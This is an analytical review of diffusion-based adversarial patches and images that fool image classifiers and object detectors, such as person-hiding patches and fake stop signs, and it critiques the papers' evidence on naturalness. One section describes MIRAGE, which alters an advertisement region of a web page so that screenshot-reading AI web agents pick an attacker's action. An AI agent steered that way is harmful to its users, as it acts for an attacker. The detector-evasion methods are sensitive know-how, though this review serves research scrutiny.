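*SCA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared attacks that edit photographs to fool image classifiers. One of them, ACA, inverts a photograph and then changes the resulting latent. Its pictures scored 5.54 on an automatic measure of visual quality, while the original photographs scored 5.15. But their LPIPS distance from the originals was 0.597, the largest among ten attacks. In one example, the original photograph showed a woman in a sled with a man beside her, and the woman was missing from the edited version. A high quality score is therefore poor evidence that an attack has preserved a photograph's appearance or subject.

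SCA ties the result more closely to the photograph. It adds independent noise to the photograph at each noise level, then calculates the random term that each denoising step needs to land exactly on the next, less noisy version. These terms stay fixed while the attack changes only the noisiest latent. A language model that can interpret pictures also writes a detailed caption, which helps steer the denoising. The LPIPS distance fell to 0.136.

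The closer likeness did not make SCA weaker than ACA. Pan and colleagues report a higher average success rate for SCA, but they include the surrogate classifier in SCA's average and not in ACA's. When the surrogate is left out of both, the two averages are within 0.6 points of each other for each of the four surrogates. However, SCA uses a better estimate of the gradient. In one test, replacing it with a common shortcut that skips the denoiser's gradient cut SCA's average success rate from 63.2% to 30.7%. Keeping the picture's appearance may therefore weaken the attack, and the better gradient may have made up for this.

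### BadPatch

BadPatch applies null-text inversion to patches against person detectors. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024) introduced the method as *DiffPatch* in December 2024. Wang and colleagues published it as BadPatch in the workshop proceedings of ICCV, a computer vision conference, in October 2025.

A captioning program writes a prompt for the chosen picture. The method then inverts the picture through 25 of the usual 50 steps, fits an unconditional embedding for each of those steps, and searches for a change $\delta$ to the halfway latent:

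$$P=\mathcal D\big(\Omega(\bar z_{T/2}+\delta,\;C,\;\{\Phi_t\})\big),\qquad|\delta_n|\le0.5\ \text{for every entry } n$$

To save memory, it uses the gradient shortcut that treats every noise prediction as constant.

Stopping halfway leaves fewer steps in which a small change to the latent can grow. It also preserves part of the picture: at Stable Diffusion's halfway point, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$ is about 0.53, so the latent retains the picture at roughly half its original strength. Stopping there would cut the uncorrected drift in the one-pixel example from 1.3 to about 0.6. Wang and colleagues tried paths of different lengths and found that 25 steps combined a high success rate with a better match between patch and prompt. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025), which attacks classifiers, likewise inverts a photograph through only a few steps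 to preserve its meaning.

The change itself need not be small. Entries of the halfway latent have a standard deviation of roughly 1, so each may move by half a standard deviation. SCA's limit is 0.1. Jiang and colleagues describe likeness to the source and attack strength as conflicting aims, and the limit sets the balance between them:

| Limit on the change | ASR | Similarity to the description |
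|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57.0% | 75.6% |
| 0.5 | 63.0% | 73.2% |
| 0.7 | 67.4% | 63.9% |

Raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.5 raises ASR by 6 points and lowers similarity by 2.4. The next increase raises ASR by 4.4 points but lowers similarity by 9.3, which supports the choice of 0.5. CLIP computes the similarity score by comparing the patch with the prompt. The score is useful only for comparisons within the paper, because Miyake and colleagues got CLIP scores of only about 24 out of 100 for edited pictures and their prompts.

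#### The loss and the mask

If the most confident box in an image belongs to someone without a patch, perhaps because the dataset has no label for them, changing the patch can do little to lower the usual loss. Wang and colleagues instead average the confidence of every box that overlaps a labeled person sufficiently:

$$L_{IoU}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1{M_i}\sum_k\mathbb 1\!\left[\max_j\text{IoU}(B_j,B'_k)>\kappa\right]D^{\,k}_{obj}(I'_i)\,D^{\,k}_{cls}(I'_i)$$

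Here $B_j$ are the labeled boxes and $B'_k$ the detector's boxes in image $i$. The indicator $\mathbb 1$ is 1 when the overlap exceeds the threshold $\kappa$ and 0 otherwise, and $M_i$ is the number of boxes that pass. Every person with a patch now contributes to the gradient. In the researchers' comparison, training was steadier and the attack became strong sooner. However, the average can be low even when the detector still finds someone. If nine boxes have a confidence of 0.05 and a tenth has 0.9, the loss is only 0.135.

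The mask lets a patch take the outline of a cartoon figure or an animal. Before inversion, a program replaces everything outside the outline with a solid color. A copy of the mask, shrunk to match the latent, then blocks changes outside the outline. The examples without a mask show distorted details, but Wang and colleagues give no measurements.

An irregular patch obstructs a detector less than a square one of the same area. With random noise in both, AP averaged over eight detectors was 73.1% for the irregular patch and 68.3% for the square. Neither patch was adversarial, so the gap comes only from shape, and an optimized irregular patch has to make up for it.

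#### Running the method twice

A finished patch can serve as the source picture for another run. The second run inverts the first patch and applies the limit of 0.5 again, so the total change from the original picture can exceed the limit. Wang and colleagues tested this on four detectors, each with a patch made for it:

| Detector | ASR, one run | ASR, two runs | Similarity, one run | Similarity, two runs |
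|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-tiny | 82.9% | 86.1% | 77.1% | 72.1% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 75.5% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 69.4% |
| YOLOv5s | 65.6% | 69.9% | 73.2% | 60.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.3% | 38.5% | 72.9% | 60.8% |

The second run makes every patch stronger but less like its description, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it makes the patches look unnatural. The trade-off is especially poor on Faster R-CNN, where ASR rises by 1.2 points and similarity falls by 12.1. The matching starting value of 73.2% suggests that the test of the second run on YOLOv5s and the test of raising the limit to 0.7 used the same detector. If so, the two changes bring about the same gain, but the second run reduces similarity more.

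BadPatch's main results come from patches that went through two runs, so the 69.9% success rate on YOLOv5s is for the patch with 60.0% similarity. The more natural patch, with 73.2% similarity, has a lower success rate.

The source picture also contributes to the result. On YOLOv5s, a gray patch had an ASR of 15.5%, the unoptimized source picture 35.0%, and the finished patch 69.9%. On DETR, a detector with a different design, the figures were 34.4%, 33.6% and 42.0%, so optimization added much less.

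These measurements concern the subject, so a patch that shows a different cat from the one in the photograph could match the caption "a cat" just as well. Wang and colleagues do not report the distance between the finished patch and its source, and their pictures show the style changing further with each run. Null-text inversion gives BadPatch a nearly exact copy to start from, but the attack then reduces some of that accuracy. The method is better suited to making a recognizable cartoon dog than to keeping a logo unaltered.

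### Diff-PGD: noise instead of inversion

Xue and colleagues' method, Diff-PGD (diffusion-based projected gradient descent), adds random noise to the source picture and then removes it, whereas BadPatch recovers the particular noise that leads back to the picture. Adding random noise permanently destroys some detail. Mokady and colleagues found that editing by partial noising could change the identity of people in a photograph. When they asked 50 participants which edit best followed the instruction while keeping the original details, 65.1% of the choices went to null-text inversion, 14.5% to partial noising and the rest to two other methods.

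The digital form of Diff-PGD limits this loss because it is designed to keep a photograph's exact appearance. It uses little noise and clips every update, usually so that no color value differs from the original by more than 16 on a scale of 255. The method can also restrict the attack to one region. After each denoising step, it then restores the surroundings from the original photograph at the matching noise level, which helps the altered region blend in. In a survey, 87 people judged its pictures realistic more often than those from an ordinary gradient attack.

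Xue and colleagues made their printed patches with Diff-Phys, a modified version that drops the limit on color changes. They cite earlier work in which even a limit of 128 was too strict for a printed attack. Diff-Phys averages the loss over random positions, sizes, brightness levels and backgrounds, and updates the patch by ordinary gradient descent. The loss has no term comparing the patch with the source, so only the starting picture and the low noise level keep it looking like the original apple or cat.

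The evidence is photographs of the computer mouse and the backpack described earlier, with ten additional camera positions for each. Xue and colleagues give no success rate for the printed patches, and the survey covered only digital pictures. The printed patches keep their subject, but the researchers report no test against a person detector or measure of how closely a patch matches its source.

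### MIRAGE: pictures shown to web agents

*MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses partial noising to attack web agents, AI systems that look at screenshots of a page and decide what to click next. The attacker controls one region of an otherwise trustworthy page, such as an advertisement. The method adds noise to the picture in that region, stopping at 30% of the full noising path, then denoises it, guided by the agent's gradient, to make the agent more likely to choose the attacker's action. It then adjusts the noisy latent and repeats these steps. It also adds faint changes to individual pixels, which can reach the agent intact because the picture never passes through a printer or a camera.

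The low noise level is meant to preserve the original advertisement, and here the researchers did measure appearance. With one agent, adding the diffusion step to the pixel changes raised the attack's success rate from 73.6% to 95.7%, but it also slightly increased the LPIPS distance from the original image, from 0.060 to 0.068.

Thirty people also compared pairs of screenshots and chose the one that looked malicious. They chose *MIRAGE* in 22 of 300 comparisons according to the results table, but in 8 according to the text. Every comparison was with another attack, and several of these attacks inserted visible text or pop-ups. The participants never compared an altered advertisement with the original, so the study does not show whether they would have noticed the change.

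## Patches from text prompts alone

The natural denoising diffusion (NDD) attack uses only a text prompt, whereas the methods in the previous sections mostly steer a diffusion model with a detector's gradient. In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023) give an image generator a prompt that names an object but describes it wrongly, such as "blue stop sign", and use the resulting picture unchanged. Detectors often report a stop sign in such pictures, while most people in a survey said there was none. Two later attacks, MAGIC and DiffSign, start from the same idea but also use a detector.

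### Adding a stop sign is different from hiding a person

Most patches described so far make a detector miss a person. An NDD patch makes it report a stop sign that isn't there, which researchers call an appearance attack. Let $s_j$ be the detector's confidence that box $j$ holds the object in question, and let $\tau$ be its threshold. The two attacks succeed under opposite conditions:

$$\text{hiding: }\max_j s_j<\tau,\qquad\text{appearance: }\max_j s_j\ge\tau$$

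A hiding patch has to keep the score of every box on the wearer below the detection threshold, even though their head, arms and legs are still visible. An appearance patch needs only one box to score above the threshold, and the patch itself can be the whole object.

An appearance attack is also easier to describe in a prompt, which can simply name the object, such as a stop sign. No ordinary phrase describes a picture that makes its wearer undetectable. Even if prompts can make a detector report a stop sign that isn't there, that isn't evidence that they can hide people, and success rates for the two tasks aren't comparable.

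### What detectors and people reported

Sato and colleagues varied four features they consider essential to human recognition: shape, color, text and pattern. For stop signs, they used all 16 combinations of changed and unchanged features and made 50 pictures per combination with each of three diffusion models. They ran the same kind of test with fire hydrants and horses. The dataset later grew to 45,820 pictures of 15 kinds of object.

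They ran five detectors on the pictures with a confidence threshold of 0.5. They also asked 82 people whether the object was present in pictures from DeepFloyd IF, the model with the highest detection rates. The first three numeric columns below give the average share of pictures in which the detectors reported a stop sign.

| Feature the prompt changes | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DeepFloyd IF | People who answered yes (DeepFloyd IF) |
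|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 74% | 98% | 56% |
| Shape | 86% | 37% | 66% | 19% |
| Color | 87% | 67% | 88% | 11% |
| Text | 82% | 68% | 88% | 7% |
| Pattern | 51% | 68% | 82% | 25% |
| All four | 6% | 28% | 32% | 8% |

Sato and colleagues report that detectors still recognized 32% of stop signs after the prompt removed all four features, but that figure is for DeepFloyd IF alone. The average for the three diffusion models was 22%. Results also varied by detector, with YOLOv3 detecting a stop sign in 60% of those DeepFloyd IF images and YOLOv5 in none. For fire hydrants with every feature changed, the detection rate was 47% with DeepFloyd IF and 3% with Stable Diffusion 2. The researchers chose stop signs, fire hydrants and horses because these had relatively high detection rates in early tests, so other objects may work less well.

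The paper's best-known result is that DeepFloyd pictures with altered text had an 88% detection rate and were "stealthy" to 93% of people. The 88% is an average over 50 pictures and five detectors, but the 93% is the share of "no" answers for just three pictures, all chosen because they had fooled at least one detector.

The 93% should also be compared with the baseline for photographs of real stop signs, where only 65% of answers were "yes". The question asks whether there is "a real" stop sign in the image, according to Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), who reused it in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Someone who recognizes a red octagon that reads "hello" as a joke stop sign would answer no. The drop from 56% to 7% therefore shows that the text greatly affects people's answers, but not that they missed the resemblance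 to a stop sign.

Ma and colleagues found that NDD pictures containing the word "STOP" fooled both people and detectors more often than those without it. Among 121 people, 68% saw a real stop sign in the pictures with the word and 26% in those without. When the researchers pasted the pictures into street scenes and other backgrounds at various sizes and angles, eight detectors reported a stop sign 45.8% of the time with the word and 15.3% without it.

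### Do non-robust features explain the attack?

Sato and colleagues attribute the attack to non-robust features, a concept from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Suppose that a classifier has to tell two classes apart, with labels $y=1$ and $y=-1$. A feature $f$ is any function that turns a picture $x$ into a number. It is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb E[y\,f(x)]$ is positive. A useful feature is robust if the correlation survives the most damaging small change $\delta$ that an attacker is allowed to make:

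$$\mathbb E\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma>0$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes. A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust. To show that such features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures almost imperceptibly so that a classifier gave them wrong labels. A new classifier trained on the altered pictures and their wrong labels still did well on ordinary, correctly labeled pictures.

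Applied to the NDD attack, the argument runs as follows:

1. People recognize a stop sign by its shape, color, text and pattern, which are robust features.
2. The prompts remove these features from the pictures.
3. Detectors still report a stop sign in many of the pictures.
4. A detector that reports a stop sign without these features must be using non-robust ones.
5. Non-robust features therefore cause the attack.

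The detection rates support premise 3, though they vary widely. Premises 2 and 4 are weaker.

#### Do the pictures lack the features?

Sato and colleagues acknowledge that a diffusion model might not follow its prompt, and they didn't have people check the whole dataset because of the cost. Some evidence suggests that the models do follow prompts about text. A program that looked for the word "stop" correctly flagged 92% of DeepFloyd's altered-text pictures as attacks.

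It is more doubtful that the models follow requests about shape. Sato and colleagues found that asking for a horse of the wrong shape raised the detection rate from 74% to 86% with DALL-E 2 and from 84% to 98% with Stable Diffusion 2. If the pictures had lost the shape of a horse, detection should have become harder.

Most of the high detection rates also come from prompts that change only one feature. A stop sign that reads "hello" can still be a red octagon, so the 88% result is weak evidence about hidden features. Only pictures that change all four features test the argument properly, and their detection rates are much lower.

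#### Could detectors be using cues that people also see?

A picture of a stop sign has visible features besides the shape, color, text and pattern that Sato and colleagues list. A blue, square stop sign may still be a flat plate on a post beside a road, with a pale border and one short word across the middle. These cues would survive small changes to the pixels, so they are robust by Ilyas and colleagues' definition. COCO, the dataset used to train the detectors, has no class for any other road sign, so "stop sign" is the nearest available label.

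Other tests show that detectors depend heavily on visible features. In *AngleRoCL*, Ji, Fu and colleagues (2025) made NDD patches with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and averaged the results over viewing angles and five detectors. The success rate fell from 60.35% with an ordinary stop-sign prompt to 30.84% with the shape changed and 27.73% with everything changed. Changing only the color lowered the success rate against YOLOv5 from 56.64% to 21.17%.

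People and detectors may give these features different weights. Ma and colleagues tested their attack with different features removed, checking each picture by eye to confirm the removal. With the text changed, 19% of people recognized a stop sign and the attack succeeded 82% of the time. With the shape changed, 35% of people recognized one and the attack succeeded 62% of the time. People relied more on the text and detectors more on the shape, which could explain the 88% result without invisible features.

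Studies disagree about whether people can see what a classifier responds to. In the eight experiments of *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019), people chose between the classifier's label and alternatives, and could often anticipate its choice. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that the agreement was weak, partly reflected guesses based on superficial features such as color, and fell to near chance under tighter controls. For NDD pictures, asking people to choose between labels would still be more informative than asking whether a stop sign is real, because they could report a resemblance without believing the object is real.

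#### The experiment with a robustified classifier

Sato and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from a method that Ilyas and colleagues devised to remove non-robust features from training data. For each training picture, the method starts from an unrelated picture and adjusts it until its internal representation in a classifier trained to resist attacks matches that of the original. The new picture then mainly contains features that this classifier uses. A second classifier, trained normally on such pictures, should rely less on non-robust features.

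Sato and colleagues compared this "robustified" classifier with a normal one. Both recognized 93% of stop signs generated from ordinary prompts. When all four features were changed, the normal classifier recognized 78% and the robustified one 61%. The researchers conclude that non-robust features play an important role.

The 17-point gap is consistent with non-robust features playing some role. But a classifier trained to rely less on them still accepted 61% of the pictures, which is a problem for the claim that they are the main cause. Most of the gap comes from DALL-E 2, where the scores were 70% and 34%. With DeepFloyd IF, they were 98% and 92%, a difference of three pictures if each test used the usual 50.

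The results for the other objects were inconclusive. For fire hydrants, the robustified classifier did far worse than the normal one on DeepFloyd pictures (20% against 90%), but slightly better on those from Stable Diffusion 2 (42% against 38%). For horses, the robustified classifier recognized only 26% of pictures from ordinary prompts, so the comparison was meaningless. Sato and colleagues note that the method may not suit pictures from COCO. The robustified classifier may also have learned less overall, which would make it worse at recognizing any unusual picture.

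They also tested whether the attack works because diffusion models and detectors share training data. They split three small datasets in half, trained diffusion models and classifiers on each half, and found that it made little difference whether a diffusion model and a classifier had used the same half. But this test used ordinary generated pictures with no features removed. The two halves of a dataset also contain the same visible and invisible regularities, so the result isn't evidence for non-robust features over visible ones.

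The comparison with an older generator is just as ambiguous. BigSleep, which searches a GAN's inputs for a picture that matches a prompt, had a detection rate of 7.5%. Sato and colleagues suggest that diffusion models may put more non-robust features into their pictures. However, diffusion models may simply draw better stop signs, since no more than 4% of people saw a stop sign in BigSleep's pictures even when the prompt asked for an ordinary one.

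The theory allows for explanations between these two. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) follows the usual view that non-robust features are noise-like and meaningless to people, unlike recognizable edges and colors. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues instead that some of them are small patterns closely tied to visible ones, so an NDD picture could contain both kinds of pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes a third possibility, "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one set of model weights. These bugs are unlikely to be the explanation here, because the same pictures fool several detectors.

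Visible cues probably account for much of the NDD attack's success, and non-robust features may add to it. Sato and colleagues say their experiments can't settle the cause. A more direct test would measure the smallest pixel change that makes the detector miss the stop sign. If non-robust features are responsible, that change should be much smaller for an NDD picture than for a photograph of a real sign detected with the same confidence.

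### MAGIC: rewriting the prompt after a failure

A patch that fools a detector by itself may not fool it in a street scene. In *MAGIC*, Xing, Chung and colleagues (2024) pasted NDD patches onto a black background and then into street scenes at the same position and size. YOLOv5 generally detected fewer stop signs in the street scenes than on the black background. Results also varied between scenes. YOLOv5 labeled one patch a stop sign with a confidence of 0.80 in one scene but did not detect it in another.

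Across six scenes and three detectors, patches with all four features changed succeeded only 4.7% to 10.3% of the time on average. In the first scene, randomly placed patches succeeded 44% of the time with the text changed and 45% with the pattern changed.

MAGIC uses GPT-4o, a language model that can also interpret pictures, in three roles. The first writes a prompt, and Stable Diffusion 2 makes a patch from it. The second chooses the patch's position and size in a picture of the scene. The third examines the result after the target detector has run on it. A separate language-model check scores how natural the position and size look. If the detector's confidence or this score is too low, the third role suggests changes and the process repeats.

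In the first scene, this raised average success to 80.66%, compared with 46.66% for the best NDD patches that MAGIC's second role had placed. Success in the other five scenes ranged from 79.33% to 90.66%.

MAGIC's loop searches without gradients. It proposes a candidate, measures the detector's response and uses that to choose the next one. A gradient would show how to change every pixel, but MAGIC gets only the detection result, so it has to find better wording by trial and error. The attacker doesn't need to know the detector's weights but does need to run the detector. The NDD attack requires neither.

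Xing and colleagues tested how much each part contributes in the first scene:

| Parts in use | Average success |
|---|---|
| Prompt writer | 3.33% |
| Prompt writer and placement | 5.33% |
| Prompt writer and detector feedback | 45.00% |
| Complete loop | 80.66% |

Feedback appears to matter most, but the test doesn't isolate its effect, because the instructions for the third role also include rules for a successful attack. These rules say to keep the object's name and alter its usual features, as in "A yellow triangle stop sign." The prompt writer's instructions don't include them. Some of the jump from 3% to 45% may therefore come from telling the language model how the NDD attack works. The better NDD prompts also achieve 45%.

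Repeated attempts could explain much of the remaining gain. NDD patches with a changed pattern fooled the three detectors 47%, 56% and 32% of the time in the first scene. If an attacker tried three such patches on each detector and the attempts were independent, at least one would work about 82% of the time on average. Xing and colleagues state no limit on the number of rounds and don't compare MAGIC with random attempts that use the detector equally often. Their results show that feedback from the detector helps, but not that the language model's reasoning works better than trying more pictures.

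Ji and colleagues tested MAGIC's prompt-writing component without the rest of the loop. The resulting patches succeeded 26.26% of the time on average across six scenes, five detectors and a full range of viewing angles, hardly more than NDD's 23.79%.

AngleRoCL uses gradients once, to train the embedding of a new word with feedback from YOLOv5, so that patches made with that word work from more angles. After that, it needs only text prompts. Adding the word to NDD prompts raised success from 23.79% to 36.02%. Asking in plain English for a sign "detectable at multiple angles in all directions" made the patches worse. As in Diff-NAT, the wording of the prompt matters, and the most useful "word" may be a learned embedding that nobody could type.

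### DiffSign: bringing the gradient back

Ma and colleagues' DiffSign also starts with a prompt for an altered sign, such as a stop sign with a ghost painted on it. This text-to-image attack does not rely on text alone, because it then uses gradients to optimize the starting noise and the unconditional embedding, as *AdvLogo* does.

The loss has two parts:

$$L=L_s+\lambda L_d,\qquad L_d=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max(0,\;\tau-s_j)^2$$

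The detection loss $L_d$ is computed over the $k$ boxes that overlap most with the pasted picture. It penalizes each box $j$ whose confidence $s_j$ of holding the target sign is below the threshold $\tau$, and it falls to zero once all $k$ confidences exceed $\tau$. The similarity loss $L_s$ uses CLIP to compare the picture with only the altered part of the prompt, such as "with a ghost on it". This encourages pictures that show the ghost instead of the word "STOP".

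If the detector finds the target sign in the generated picture, DiffSign crops the picture to that sign before pasting it onto a background. Without cropping, the optimizer tends to create extra signs elsewhere in the picture, which would be useless on a patch. To save computation, DiffSign uses the gradient shortcuts of Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues for the noise and those of *AdvLogo* for the embedding.

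Ma and colleagues used YOLOv5 as the surrogate and tested the attacks in 1,000 digital scenes with random backgrounds, sizes and rotations. DiffSign's success rate averaged 82.7% across eight detectors, compared with 15.3% for NDD patches without the word "STOP". DiffSign succeeded 82.2% of the time on YOLOv5 and did worst on DETR, at 42.0%. SIB, an older attack that optimizes pixels, succeeded 98.6% of the time on its surrogate, YOLOv3, but averaged only 17.0%. About a fifth of the people surveyed took the DiffSign pictures for real stop signs, so more convincing pictures don't explain its higher success rate. All three attacks also had some success in printed tests.

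Removing parts of the loss shows what the gradient contributes. Without the detection loss, success on stop signs fell from 82.2% to 0.9%. The prompt still asked for a stop sign, but the similarity loss pulled the picture toward the ghost and left almost nothing that a detector would recognize. This is some evidence against the idea that naming a stop sign is enough to embed invisible features, although the similarity loss may have removed those too. Without the similarity loss, success rose to 88.6%, but the word "STOP" often reappeared.

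The attack also depends on how well the diffusion model can draw the object. For a Chinese speed limit sign, which Stable Diffusion draws poorly, optimization from random noise succeeded only 14.6% of the time. Starting from an inverted picture of the real sign and replacing part of its description raised the success rate to 82.5%.

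## What "natural" means and how it has been measured

Researchers who call a patch natural may mean that it looks like a real picture, that it shows what the prompt described, that it fits the place where it appears, or that people neither notice nor suspect it. They often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the others. In the survey on NDD patches, people only had to say whether a picture contained a real stop sign, which is different from all four claims.

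Many papers claim that their attacks look natural without offering evidence. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Simin Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 attacks that use physical objects. Twenty of the papers emphasized that their attack looked natural or stealthy, but 11 of those reported no experiment to test this. Eleven relied on the attack's resemblance to a natural picture, without showing that such a picture looks natural wherever it appears. Only five tested the claim on people, and their procedures differed widely.

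### Testing the claims on hard cases

A patch can satisfy some of the four claims and fail others.

| Patch | Looks like a real picture | Shows what the prompt said | Fits the place | Escapes notice or suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect dog portrait floating in the sky | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The same portrait on a T-shirt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Noticed, but hardly suspicious |
| Perfect bird made from the prompt "a dog", on a T-shirt | Yes | No | Yes | Noticed, but hardly suspicious |
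| Dog with five legs, on a T-shirt | Only from a distance | Yes | Yes | Depends on the distance |
| Colored static on a T-shirt | No | No prompt | Perhaps, as an abstract print | Noticed, and possibly suspicious |
| Blank gray square on a gray wall | No | No prompt | Yes | Yes |

Xing and colleagues pasted NDD patches into three scenes at the same position and size. In one scene the patches could pass for advertising boards, in another they hung in the sky, and in the third they looked out of place on the front of a building. Only the surroundings had changed, so no score computed from the patch alone could reflect the difference. Their method, MAGIC, therefore has a separate step for choosing the position.

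Diff-NAT deliberately changes a patch's subject, for example from a dog to a bird, so a poor match with the first prompt is not evidence that the patch looks unrealistic.

"Looks like a real picture" can mean that a patch passes for a photograph or that it looks like an ordinary printed image. A cartoon dog on a shirt meets only the second definition. MAGIC's instructions for writing prompts specify a patch that people will take for abstract art of no particular category, rather than a photograph or a recognizable drawing.

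People can also notice a patch without becoming suspicious, and someone who wears one in public mainly needs to avoid suspicion. A large dog on a shirt attracts attention, and a guard may remember it, but it doesn't make anyone suspect an attack on the camera.

### Rating the picture by itself

Lin and colleagues showed 114 people examples of what they meant by a natural-looking patch, then asked them to label pictures as natural or unnatural. Their own patch looked natural to 69.29% of participants, NAP to 14.03%, AdvPatch to 2.63% and a real picture to 99.99%. Showing people beforehand what to count as natural may have affected the results.

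The first three percentages correspond to 79, 16 and 3 of the 114 votes, so each method was probably represented by a single picture. No number of votes out of 114 gives 99.99%, which may stand for a unanimous result. The diffusion patch's lead over NAP is far too large to be chance for these pictures, but it is weaker evidence about the two methods in general. In He and colleagues' survey of 25 people, 75% found a NAP patch natural. NAP's scores in the two surveys differ by 61 points, more than the 55-point gap between NAP and the diffusion patch in Lin and colleagues' survey. Different pictures, and perhaps different ideas of what counts as natural, can affect the scores as much as the choice of generator.

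The second part of the survey is better evidence for the comparison with NAP. Lin and colleagues showed people six pairs of patches, one from each method and both targeting the same detector, and asked which was more natural. Between 64.0% and 93.0% of people chose the diffusion patch, with an average of 80.8%. A direct comparison is less affected by how strict each person's standard is, and using six pairs makes the result depend less on any one picture. But the result is only relative, since both patches in a pair could look odd.

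In a third part, people ranked three pictures at a time, and some placed a diffusion patch above a real picture. They may have preferred a tidy portrait to an ordinary snapshot, or taken "natural" to mean pleasant, so the ranking doesn't show that the patch looked more realistic.

#### Why votes from a fixed set give only a ranking

Yan and colleagues had 45 people each choose the four most natural patches from a set of 16, which contained six Diff-NAT patches and ten from seven other methods. The Diff-NAT patch made for YOLOv3 was chosen most often, by 34 people (75.56%). The other five Diff-NAT patches got 17, 16, 14, 14 and 12 votes. The most popular patch from another method also got 17.

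The 75.56% is the share of participants who included the winning patch in their four choices, not the share who found it natural. Everyone had to choose four of the 16 patches, so the survey would have produced 180 votes and an average score of 25% whether the patches all looked like static or all looked like photographs. A patch that everyone considered natural, but only the fifth best, would get no votes. The set contained no real picture to show how high a patch could score.

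This also explains how the patches of Lin and colleagues could do so well in their own survey but less well here, where neither of their two patches got more than 17 votes. Their survey asked whether a patch was natural, while this one asked whether it was among the four best. Their patches may also have differed between the two surveys.

The middle of the ranking is uncertain too. With 45 participants, a difference of five votes can easily arise by chance, so the survey can't reliably rank most Diff-NAT patches against the best patches from other methods. Diff-NAT was also more likely to produce the winner because it had six patches in the survey, while no other method had more than two. Average votes per patch are a fairer comparison, at 17.8 for Diff-NAT and 7.3 for its rivals. Without the winner, the Diff-NAT average falls to 14.6, which is still twice that of the rivals. The survey therefore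 supports the claim that Diff-NAT patches tend to look more natural than the others in the set, but not that they look natural in absolute terms.

A rating scale can have the same weakness. For *Patch of Invisibility* (2023), 40 people rated nine patches from 1 to 7 for how authentic they looked. The researchers averaged the ratings and converted them to a scale from 0 to 100. The scores run from exactly 0 to 100, which suggests that the conversion gave the worst patch 0 and the best 100. If so, a score of 58 measures a patch only relative to the worst and best in the set, and adding a patch rated below the current worst would raise that score.

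### Rating the patch in its surroundings

None of these surveys tested whether a patch fits its surroundings, but Simin Li and colleagues did, using attacks on cars in a driving simulator. They made 2,688 images with different backgrounds, lighting, angles and distances. Each of 126 participants looked at an image for 2.5 seconds while a device tracked their eyes, then rated its naturalness from 1 to 5.

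Even unaltered cars in the simulator scored 3.93 on average, well short of 5, which makes their score a useful reference. The most natural of five attacks scored 2.77. None of the five used a diffusion model, so the scores don't carry over to diffusion patches, but the effects of the setting may carry over.

Choosing a favorable viewing condition raised naturalness by up to 34.73%. The attacks looked more natural from farther away and in brighter light. Replacing the source picture with one of a cat raised the scores of three attacks by 5% to 8%. An attack called UPC looked more natural overall than one called AdvCam, but AdvCam looked more natural at 10 meters and from some angles. The result of comparing two patches in a single scene may therefore change if the viewer moves. Simin Li and colleagues recommend reporting naturalness under several conditions.

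Eye tracking showed that people gave lower naturalness ratings when their gaze was more concentrated or stayed more on the car. But unlike a passer-by, they knew they had to judge naturalness, so they may have been searching the car for faults.

*IAP* (2025), which introduces a method for making nearly invisible patches, tests more directly whether people notice a patch. Its 28 participants all had a background in machine learning, and 82% were familiar with adversarial examples. They saw 20 pairs of images, each with one clean and one attacked version, and chose whether the left image, the right image, both or neither looked adversarial. They identified the attacked image 4.2% of the time for the new method and 94.5% of the time for an older one called MPGD.

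This is a demanding test, since the participants were experts who were looking for an attack. But it doesn't suit a patch that people are meant to see. A picture of a dog on a shirt would fail every time because the clean photograph has no dog, even if nobody on the street would find the shirt odd. To test for suspicion, researchers could show people photographs of shirts with adversarial and ordinary pictures, without mentioning attacks, and later ask whether anything had seemed odd. None of the surveys described here used this method.

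### Automatic measures

Surveys are slow and expensive, so researchers also score naturalness with software. Xianyi Chen and colleagues concluded in 2023 that no suitable measure existed and relied on surveys instead.

CLIP similarity is a common choice. For a picture $P$ with the vector $f(P)$ and a text $c$ with the vector $g(c)$, it is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\text{sim}(P,c)=\frac{f(P)\cdot g(c)}{\|f(P)\|\,\|g(c)\|}$$

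A score based on the prompt measures how well the patch matches its description. When BadPatch's similarity fell on a second run, for example, the patches had moved away from their prompts. A high score is weak evidence that a picture looks real, because a dog with five legs may still match "a dog" well. Lin and colleagues instead compare the finished patch with the initial one, which measures how much the picture has changed. Neither score depends on the patch's surroundings, so the portrait in the sky would score as well as the one on a shirt.

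*AdvLogo*'s patches consistently score higher than NAP's on an aesthetic measure, which rates how attractive a picture is. Attractiveness often accompanies good image quality, but it doesn't show that a picture looks real, since a painting of a dragon can also be beautiful. The prompt in *AdvLogo* also includes "8k", which people add to prompts to get polished pictures. This may raise the score without making the patch any less suspicious.

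MAGIC's language-model rating, which runs from 0 to 1, can penalize an implausibly placed patch, such as a dog in the sky, which CLIP and the aesthetic score cannot. But the model is instructed to consider only the patch's position and size, so a square of static in a plausible position could get a high rating.

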